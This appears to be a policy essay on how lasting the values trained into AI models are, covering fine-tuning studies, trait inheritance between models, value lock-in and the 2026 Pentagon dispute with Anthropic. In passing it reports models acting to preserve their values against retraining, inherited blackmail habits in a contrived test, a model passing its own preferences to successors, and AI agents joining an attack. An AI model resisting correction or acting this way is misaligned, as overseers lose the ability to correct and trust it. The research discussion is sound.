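Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama model on a dataset of real chatbot conversations, the probability that it would answer neutrally on immigration rose by 0.38. Nearly all of the rise came in the first 9% of this stage. Fine-tuning the same model on machine-written exercises hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions on immigration. A developer can therefore set a model's values early in fine-tuning and without meaning to.

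The next stage, preference training, teaches the model to favour one of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference datasets barely change values, because the preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style. This slightly understates the effect, since one training method raised the probability of support on climate change by 0.27. They then built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for and one against a position. With this sharper contrast, one method shifted the models' stances substantially. Another, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, left them almost unchanged. A developer can weaken that penalty, and so partly controls how firmly a value stays in place.

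Frontier models may behave similarly. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) compares the released versions of two Gemini models with versions that had gone through only pretraining (the initial training on text) and supervised fine-tuning. The released and earlier versions scored about the same on tests of misaligned choices, unsafe answers and cheating. The researchers warn that this result may not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini.

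Values added after pretraining can be easy to lose. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model to two springs joined end to end. Pretraining data is the stiff spring and alignment data, which teaches the model how to behave, is the soft one. If somebody trains the model on a small amount of new material, their theory says that

pretraining data × movement away from it ≈ alignment data × movement away from it

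If there is a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the model moves a thousand times as far from what it learned in alignment training.

Ji and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first saved three copies of a model at successive points in fine-tuning and trained each on another's answers. In all 27 comparisons, the training error was lower when a later copy learned from an earlier one than the other way round. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and earlier answers may just have been easier to predict. In the second, more convincing experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and then on up to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. Models with more good training started out better but deteriorated faster. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and those with more pretraining. However, the largest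 model in these tests had only 7 billion parameters, and the researchers say they have not followed the effect through a model's whole development.

Later work mostly agrees that values added late in training are fragile. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) treats it as established that aligned values are fragile under fine-tuning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier research in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining survived much better.

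If that is right, a developer who wants lasting values should introduce them early. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 3 billion parameters. They wrote a constitution, had another model write short first-person comments based on it, and inserted the comments into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. One version was trained on the comments from the beginning of pretraining, and another only in the last part. Both then had the same post-training.

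The version with early comments ranked truthfulness and justice highest among sixteen values, while the version with late comments ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models without any comments. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training, the early version also chose the risky option less often than the late version, by about 4 percentage points in a smaller experiment and 19 in the larger one, so early training may matter more as models grow. Late comments were enough to protect against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. The gains shrank when the post-training data did not match the character in the comments.

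Developers can also make values from post-training harder to remove. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train traits such as honesty and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three tests of general alignment fell by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16, compared with 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27 for an earlier model without the reinforcement learning. But the earlier model had also had no ordinary reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that large amounts of any such training might entrench behaviour.

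A method that protects good values against bad training might also make bad values harder to correct. Jagadeesh and colleagues found some evidence against this, but only for prompts. A prompt that asked for harmful medical answers lowered their model's score by about 0.12, compared with 0.25 for a model with the same amount of ordinary training. A prompt that asked for careful answers raised both scores by about 0.09. Nobody knows whether the same would hold for further training, or for a model that started with bad values. Some models have also acted to preserve their values when told they would be retrained.

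Retraining can also fail because the training data is poor. Barreto and colleagues fine-tuned their two models on examples of the new moderation policies with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Compared with instructions alone, this made the models follow the policy more often in two of eight cases and less often in six. Some of the training sets were small and lopsided, so the result may reflect poor data rather than values that resist retraining. A company or government correcting a model in a hurry could easily use similarly poor data.

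Most of this is reassuring for wartime decisions. An official who wanted to change a model's values within weeks would have to use post-training or a system prompt, since pretraining a new model takes months. The fastest changes are therefore likely to be the easiest to undo. But undoing them may not restore the model's earlier values, because the model may drift towards whatever it learned in pretraining.

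### Traits that pass to the next model

Replacing AI models frequently removes a value only if the new models don't inherit it. They may inherit it because developers use existing models to write and grade training data for new ones. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) goes much further, proposing that a teacher model supply all of a student model's training data and pass on its values along with its knowledge.

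The best-known experiment on inheritance is Cloud and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. The effect appeared when teacher and student had started from the same base model. If values could pass between models this way, developers would not find them by inspecting the training data.

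Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect much more fragile. They repeated the experiment on small open models with 10,000 number sequences for each trait. In one version a student that had mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers did so in 50.4% after training, but only if the system prompt was the same as during training. Without the prompt the figure was 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on. It is therefore an unlikely way for values to spread through ordinary large-scale training. (Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are secret, so Nief and colleagues could not repeat that part.)

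Models can pick up traits from another model's written answers, even without hidden signals in numbers. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) examines undesirable habits that Gemini models share, including refusing to believe that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, using 10,000 prompts from another organisation's dataset. The model picked up both habits when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but largely didn't when other companies' models had written them.

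For each habit, the researchers found a set of prompts, about 5 to 10% of the total, that seemed to be responsible. Deleting these prompts had almost no effect, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with another model's answers removed the habit. After the deletion, the remaining data apparently still produced the habit, but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to milder examples of it or to the overall character that Gemini's answers suggest. It was probably not subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models had started from different weights. A third habit, expressing distress when a user keeps saying the model is wrong, hardly depended on which model had written the answers. The researchers present the work as informal and preliminary.

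Even a trait that passes on reliably may not last long. Suppose each new model keeps a share *r* of the trait's strength in the previous one. After *n* generations the share left is *r*ⁿ. At one model every six months, forty generations take twenty years:

| Share kept by each new model | Left after 10 generations | Left after 40 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% |

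Real inheritance won't be this regular. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the new models doubted the date less often than the models that taught them, but resorted to blackmail more often. If that pattern continued, the first habit would fade and the second would grow until somebody noticed. The table still shows that a value needs almost perfect inheritance to last for decades, unless developers keep restoring it. They can do this by training each model on the same written principles, so that the value's survival depends on the document rather than on inheritance between models.

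How much people notice depends on how much of the work they still do. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the company said it had used its own models to rate who led what. The figure covers research in general, so it doesn't measure Claude's influence on its successors' values. Still, this growth makes the inheritance of values more important, because a person who reviews a project's results may not see how each training example was chosen.

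A model could also shape its successor deliberately. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) points out that models already write training data, evaluate unfinished models and steer training runs. Some of the models it examines describe themselves in a way that allows for more than one self, and these tend to prefer replicating themselves. If such a model treats its successor as another self, it has a reason to pass on its own preferences instead of following the developer's requirements, and the danger grows as people check less of this work.

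### Institutions that depend on a model

Users may not want a model replaced. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, and many people who liked the older model's warmer manner protested. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Users' dependence on the model kept it available for about six more months, a much shorter extension than dependence gives a government agency.

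Organisations can depend on software for decades. In April 2020 the governor of New Jersey appealed for programmers who knew COBOL, a language from 1959, because the state's unemployment system still ran on it. Replacing an AI model is technically easier, since a company can often switch by changing one line of code. But the company then has to check that its instructions still work, because the same policy can produce quite different decisions in different models, as Barreto and colleagues found. A platform that moderates posts with a model adopts some of that model's judgements and may gradually come to see them as its own rules.

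Tests and contracts are the clearest way for a value to outlast the model it was trained into. The Pentagon wants new models in service within 30 days of release, so no single model will last long there, but each may have to pass the same benchmark for objectivity. Developers would then train every generation to pass it, and the office that wrote the benchmark would have a reason to defend it. A value that lasts through many models this way would have the support of an office and suppliers, as did the wartime powers that outlasted their wars.

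### Orders that need no officials

Wartime governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, leak or become exhausted. In September 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in occupied Copenhagen, warned Danish politicians that the Nazis were about to deport the country's Jews. Danes hid them and ferried more than 7,000 people to Sweden, and the Germans caught fewer than 500. In 1917, after a disastrous offensive, soldiers in about half the French army's divisions refused to keep attacking, and their commanders stopped large assaults for months.

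People often don't refuse. Soldiers removed about 120,000 Japanese Americans and their immigrant parents from their homes with little resistance from within the government. But officials who cooperate still remember and keep records. Researchers later found documents showing that the government had withheld evidence from the Supreme Court in Fred Korematsu's case, and a federal judge threw out his conviction in 1983.

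A workforce of AI agents could remove much of this limit. Suppose each person who knows about a secret and abusive order has a 0.1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is less than 1% if 5,000 people know (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰), but 98% if only 20 do. Real people influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but automating most of the work would make such an order easier to keep secret. AI agents also don't desert, and nobody has to persuade them one at a time.

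*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists a takeover by the people who control superintelligence among the main dangers of advanced AI, alongside a takeover by the AI itself. Current systems are far from making officials unnecessary. They can write reports, sort files and break into computers, but people still have to make arrests and guard prisoners. Surveillance, censorship and denying benefits involve less physical work, so an abusive government could automate them first.

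Training can also create a limit that human workforces lack. If a developer trains a model to refuse unlawful orders and the training holds, every copy will tend to refuse them, though copies don't always act alike. In the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part. A government can replace a reluctant general with a willing one, but to overcome a model's refusal it would have to retrain or replace the model. Whoever sets the model's values decides whether this limit exists, which is one reason the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over such restrictions went to court.

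Some people want trained values to last because they could make a government's promises more credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A president's promise is weak evidence because the next president may want something else, and even the same president may have a change of mind once the country is much stronger. One measure the paper considers is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the principles for American models. Such a promise would not depend on who held office, but other governments would need a way to check the training, and they would know that the developer could retrain the model.

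### The lock-in argument

The fear behind much of this is that a few people could fix the world's values more or less permanently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most careful case that this is possible in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). They use "artificial general intelligence" to mean AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Their argument has four main premises.

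They start from the fact that computers can store a detailed description of values without error. Constitutions leave room for interpretation and their authors die, but a computer could preserve whole AI systems, or even simulated human minds, to answer questions about what the founders meant. They also assume that developers will learn to build AI systems that faithfully pursue a chosen set of values. These systems could check one another against stored originals and reset any that had drifted.

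The third premise is that these systems could do all the work an institution needs, so it would no longer depend on recruiting people who might disagree with it and would never face a succession crisis. The fourth premise is that the institution would be strong enough to defeat any challenger, for instance because most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up. If all four premises hold, the values could last for millions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely or good.

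MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the decisions might come soon and be rushed. They estimate that the total intellectual work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total people can do. Once the two are about equal, research would accelerate sharply, and a century of technological progress could take less than a decade. Human discussion and lawmaking would not speed up to match.

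They illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century running ten times as fast. The Second World War lasts about seven months, Hiroshima is bombed three months after the Manhattan Project starts, and the Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours. They quote Robert Kennedy's view that his brother's advisers would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within a day. In such a period, governments would face one hard-to-reverse decision after another. Some opportunities would close before AI advisers were good enough to help, so it would not be safe to leave everything to later, wiser systems.

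| Premise | Present evidence |
|---|---|
| Computers can preserve values exactly | Strong for the weights. A written description still needs interpreting. |
| Developers can make AI pursue chosen values faithfully | Weak. Fine-tuning sets some values by accident, and further training erodes others. |
| AI can do all of an institution's work | Partial. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, under supervision. |
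| One institution can defeat every challenger | Very little. Several companies and at least two countries compete near the frontier. |
| Progress becomes too fast for institutions | Partial. Models change faster than laws, but nobody has seen a century of progress in a decade. |

The premise about faithful pursuit matters most for value-setting, and the training studies have mixed implications for it. Developers can't yet install and keep exactly the values they want, which makes deliberate lock-in hard. They also can't reliably remove a habit by deleting the data that seems to cause it, so unintended traits could persist for several generations even though nobody can preserve the intended ones. Better training methods would help with both problems but also make deliberate lock-in easier. Methods like those of Minder and colleagues, which root values more deeply, would be equally useful to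 a government that wanted to entrench itself.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme case, but values that lasted for much less time could still do harm. Values that governed most AI systems for thirty years could shape a generation's schooling, news and public services before anyone changed them. They would last that long, even without error-free storage or a world government, if a few developers trained each new generation of models on the same principles and their largest customers required it.

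Competition is currently the main obstacle to making the values trained into AI models more permanent, because users and governments can switch to a developer with different values. A decisive victory in the AI race would remove that obstacle. People who want their own side to win so that it can set the values are therefore asking for an end to competition, which is the condition for lock-in that is furthest from being met.

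## Control over private suppliers: the 1952 steel seizure and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that dislikes the values of a developer's models can try to force the developer to change them instead of switching to a competitor. American presidents have pressured private suppliers in several wars. In the best-known case, President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.

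### Steel in the Korean War

In early 1952 the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. The government controlled wages and prices because of the Korean War, and in March a federal board recommended a pay rise. The companies would not pay it unless they could charge about 12 dollars more per ton, and price officials offered much less. The union had already put off its strike for 99 days and set it for 9 April.

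A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running their plants as managers for the United States, and the same workers went on making the same steel. The next morning, Truman told Congress about the seizure and acknowledged that it could overrule him, but Congress took no action.

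Existing laws gave Truman other options. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let a president ask a court to postpone a strike for 80 days, but Truman thought the union had waited long enough. The Defense Production Act at the time also let the government take private property, but the government's lawyers called the procedure too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by 6 votes to 3.

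Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that this order had no basis in either. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and rejected the idea. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, thought Truman could keep the mills open to carry out the defence programmes Congress had voted for, at least until Congress acted. Truman gave the mills back at once. The union struck for 53 days, and the settlement included a price rise of $5.20 a ton.

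The 1952 steel dispute was over wages, prices and who had the authority to settle them, not over what the government could do with the steel. A company that sold steel plate for tanks had no say in where the army sent them, and it could not have made plate that restricted where they went.

### What a president can order

Courts now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who as Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general had defended the 1941 seizure of an aircraft plant. Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories by what Congress had done.

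- If Congress has authorised an action, expressly or by implication, the president has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate to him. Courts rarely stop him.
- If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, he has only his own powers. Jackson called part of this area a "zone of twilight", where the president and Congress may share authority and the result depends on events.
- If the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its lowest. He can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond the control of Congress.

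Jackson decided that Truman had acted against the will of Congress, which had set other procedures for taking property. He also doubted that the Constitution gave presidents unwritten emergency powers. He thought the framers suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

The Defense Production Act gives a president the authorisation that Truman lacked. The parts on seizing property and controlling wages and prices lapsed in 1953, but a president can still require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defence and to fill it before other customers' orders. He can also allocate scarce materials and services, and expand production by lending companies money or promising to buy their products. President Trump used the act in 2020 to have General Motors make ventilators.

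The act also lets the government demand information from companies. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that used this power to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No president has used the act to tell a developer which requests its model must comply with.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

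Anthropic and the Pentagon worked together for well over a year before they fell out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to 200 million dollars. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that three other American developers got agreements of the same size.

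Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But their terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The January 2026 memorandum then extended this demand to every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons alone. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

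Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no vendor would have a veto over his department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of government systems, if it did not accept "all lawful uses" within three days. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

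Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and threatened to "use the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply" during a phase-out of up to six months. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for unrelated work. He signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about the contract wording and said they were "very close here".

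The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the act would have allowed it. An order to supply Claude without the two contractual limits would at least have concerned an existing product. An order to train a different model would have been much harder to justify under the act, because the regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. The government may therefore find it easier to use the act to change usage rules than to change the values in a model's weights.

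### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law had its own route for challenges. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco provisionally blocked the measures that month and ruled against the government on 27 August.

The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence before Lin contradicted this. Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model first. By the end, the government relied mainly on its distrust of a company that had criticised it in the press.

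She found that the designation was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government had also given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, although the situation was not urgent enough to justify that. The law required Hegseth to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, and he had not done so. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised his ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

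Lin also thought the government's later conduct showed that it did not really fear sabotage. In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which the National Security Agency reportedly began to use.

Anthropic won in California on free speech, fair procedure and the wording of a statute. But Lin ruled against its claim that the measures violated the separation of powers, the principle on which Truman lost.

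### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation and in April refused to suspend that designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon gets vital AI "during an active military conflict". War with Iran had begun at about the time of the designation.

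On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and he found that these had stopped the model more than once from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

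Lin had seen some of the same incidents very differently and found no sign of sabotage in them. The refusals she discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the case of the foreign operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Katsas was instead asking whether the department could count on the model to perform, and a well-meant refusal matters as much to that question as a hostile one.

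The judges also disagreed about free speech. Katsas concluded that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic because it rejected a contract term, not because of its opinions. He found the procedure fair because the department notified the company promptly and then let it contest the decision.

### What "manipulate" means

Both designations used the phrase "supply chain risk", but the two laws define it differently.

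| | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (section 4713) | Older defence procurement law (section 3252) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "any person" | "an adversary" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" |
| Effect on the system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function |
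| Court and result | D.C. Circuit upheld the designation | California court set it aside |

Lin held that a contractor does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its terms. In her view, the older law concerns hidden acts such as planting malicious code.

Katsas focused on the word "manipulate". He held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive, because the developer deliberately changes how the model works. He wrote that the risk was a "certainty" because Anthropic says that it trains Claude this way. He did not question the company's "noble intentions", as RedState quotes him, and he accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but he said that the law before him did not require one.

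Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, dissented. According to the National Law Review, she relied on the rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. "Or otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she would limit it to subversive or deceptive acts. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that any contractor with terms the secretary dislikes must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

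The wording gives each side some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and "extract data" does not imply a bad motive, which supports Katsas's reading. "Any person" is also plainly broader than "an adversary". But if every deliberate change to a product counts as manipulation, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" add almost nothing, and courts usually try to avoid readings that make words in a statute redundant. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

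The majority's reading could apply very broadly. The National Law Review points out that a software company able to cut off a customer for not paying could count as a risk, because it could "deny" the government its service. The reading could reach even further in AI, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons. Even a developer that trained a model to pass the Pentagon's test of objectivity would be manipulating its function in the ordinary sense of the word. The secretary must still find that excluding a product is necessary for national security and that milder measures are not reasonably available. But if judges readily accept those findings, the law lets him choose which developers to exclude, even though all of them shape their models' behavior through training.

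Both rulings stand for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the exclusion of Claude from covered defence work as binding, while the California injunction still protects Anthropic from the other designation. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

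### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where nobody has shown hostility. The petition also argues that the secretary skipped the notice that Congress required. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026).

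By late November, the full D.C. Circuit had not announced whether it would rehear Anthropic's case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to do so because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast, since full courts turn down most rehearing requests. In early December, the same court declined to reconsider a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations (Lotshaw, 2026: *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*).

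### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off his funding, but neither can dismiss the head of Anthropic. If suppliers may decide which lawful operations their products will support, a developer with different politics could refuse to let its models help defend Taiwan, or withhold them from an administration it disliked. Michael celebrated the September ruling, saying that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". Amodei himself accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

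Soldiers also have a practical need to know before an operation starts whether a tool will work. Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it was a poor arrangement for a military emergency.

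Anthropic's defenders can reply that refusing to sell for two purposes does not give a company command of an army. The Pentagon could buy from someone else, as Hegseth pointed out in February, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was also mostly about reliability. An aircraft maker that publishes a maximum load isn't vetoing missions, although a buyer may decide to accept the risk of exceeding it.

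The limit on surveillance was more political, and the phrase "all lawful uses" offers less protection there than it seems to, because the executive decides first what is lawful, often in secret. Government lawyers defended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records for years before an appeals court held in 2015 that the Patriot Act did not authorise it. Anyone worried that this could happen again has reason to want a second limit that doesn't depend on the same lawyers.

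Penalizing developers for stating their limits openly could also give them more reason to train limits into their models without disclosing them. Anthropic told its customer what it would not allow, and that openness became part of the case against it. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes the company's claim that the government had abandoned the idea of an "operational veto" and now feared that its tests might miss restrictions hidden in future models.

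Both principles can usually hold, because a government may refuse to buy and a company may refuse to sell. Ending the contract would have protected the military from a supplier it did not trust, though perhaps not from Claude inside other contractors' products. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could prefer a complete break to a slow review of each system. But Hegseth's order barring contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic went far beyond what either protection required, since a contractor's use of Claude for its own bookkeeping would not stop a weapon from working.

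The appeal to elected government also favours Congress more than it favours the secretary. Congress could ban fully autonomous weapons, or forbid suppliers to restrict lawful military use, and either law would have a better claim to public consent than Anthropic's terms or Hegseth's deadline. Henderson thinks Congress passed the 2018 act to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. Statutes often apply to problems legislators didn't foresee, but the 2018 act isn't evidence that Congress considered who should set an AI system's values.

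### Pressure without an order

The Defense Production Act came up again in November 2026, after Nvidia lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a scandal that was dragging down the stock market. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI. According to the games site Attack of the Fanboy, the Washington Post cited three unnamed people who said that senior Pentagon officials, including Hegseth, had discussed using the act as leverage to get Huang back. An unnamed Pentagon official said that the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor his deputies had proposed any such thing.

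Huang returned, and Trump said he had personally convinced the board. It is unclear whether anyone mentioned the act to Nvidia. Someone familiar with the board's thinking said the directors did not feel threatened.

Bill Greenwalt, who studies the act at the American Enterprise Institute, said it mainly puts government orders ahead of other customers', and experts saw no clear way to use it to appoint an executive. But one administration official told the Post that the government could have made Nvidia shift production to military projects, limiting its plans and profit. If the account is right, officials thought a lawful order under the act could hurt the company enough to make it accept a demand the act does not authorise.

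A threat of this kind would leave a court with little to review. Truman issued a written order, and the steel companies could challenge it the same night. If a board changes its mind after a telephone call, there may be no order to challenge and nobody who wants to sue. Peter Harrell, a lawyer at Georgetown, told the Post that the administration prefers "getting five companies in a room and kind of telling them what to do" to writing regulations. A developer could change its principles after such a meeting without the public learning why.

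### How much power the developers have

Unlike steelmakers, developers can train refusals into their product before anyone buys it. When Sawyer took over the mills, he controlled everything he needed, because the steel and the workers were the same as before. A government that took over a developer would still need skilled people willing to retrain its models.

Lin found that the two military limits in dispute were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical way to enforce on the Pentagon's systems. Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would train the limits into its models, because it was "willing and able" to do so. The power to build limits into the product, which steelmakers lacked, therefore entered the case mainly as a prediction about future models.

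The steelmakers were harder to replace than Anthropic. A strike across the industry would have stopped nearly all American steel production, and the government could not have quickly bought enough elsewhere. Anthropic was one of several suppliers. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. Anthropic could keep the limits on its own models, but it could not stop the military from using other companies' AI without those limits. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had much more reason to use the Defense Production Act.

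Money was a weak means of pressure by itself. The direct contract was worth at most 200 million dollars, and the D.C. Circuit noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had passed 900 billion since the exclusion. The contract was therefore about 0.02% of the company's value:

200 million ÷ 900 billion ≈ 0.0002

The order to other contractors was much more dangerous to Anthropic because it could have driven away customers throughout the economy. The company says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business. In June the Commerce Department also reportedly put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, but lifted them within three weeks.

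Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon's business, and Hegseth removed Claude from the Pentagon's systems without getting the company to change its terms. Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's newest model, and in September the company joined the voluntary White House accord on AI. The claim that "private developers hold much of the power" accurately describes who trains the models, but it leaves out the many ways a government can penalize a refusal. Developers and governments compete for power over the values of AI systems, and a developer has less of that power when rivals will supply what it won't.

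This narrows the difference from wartime but does not remove it. The state can still press private suppliers as hard as it did in the 1950s, and perhaps harder, because contractors in every industry now use AI. But even a successful order would not by itself change a model the way an order to a steelworks would change its production.

### What the rulings do to the deference prediction

Judges made four main rulings on Anthropic's requests between March and September 2026. Judge Lin ruled for the company twice, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon twice. This split counts against the prediction that courts mostly side with the executive in dangerous times, especially because the April order shows that judges knew there was a war. The steel case also counts against it, since Truman lost while American troops were fighting in Korea.

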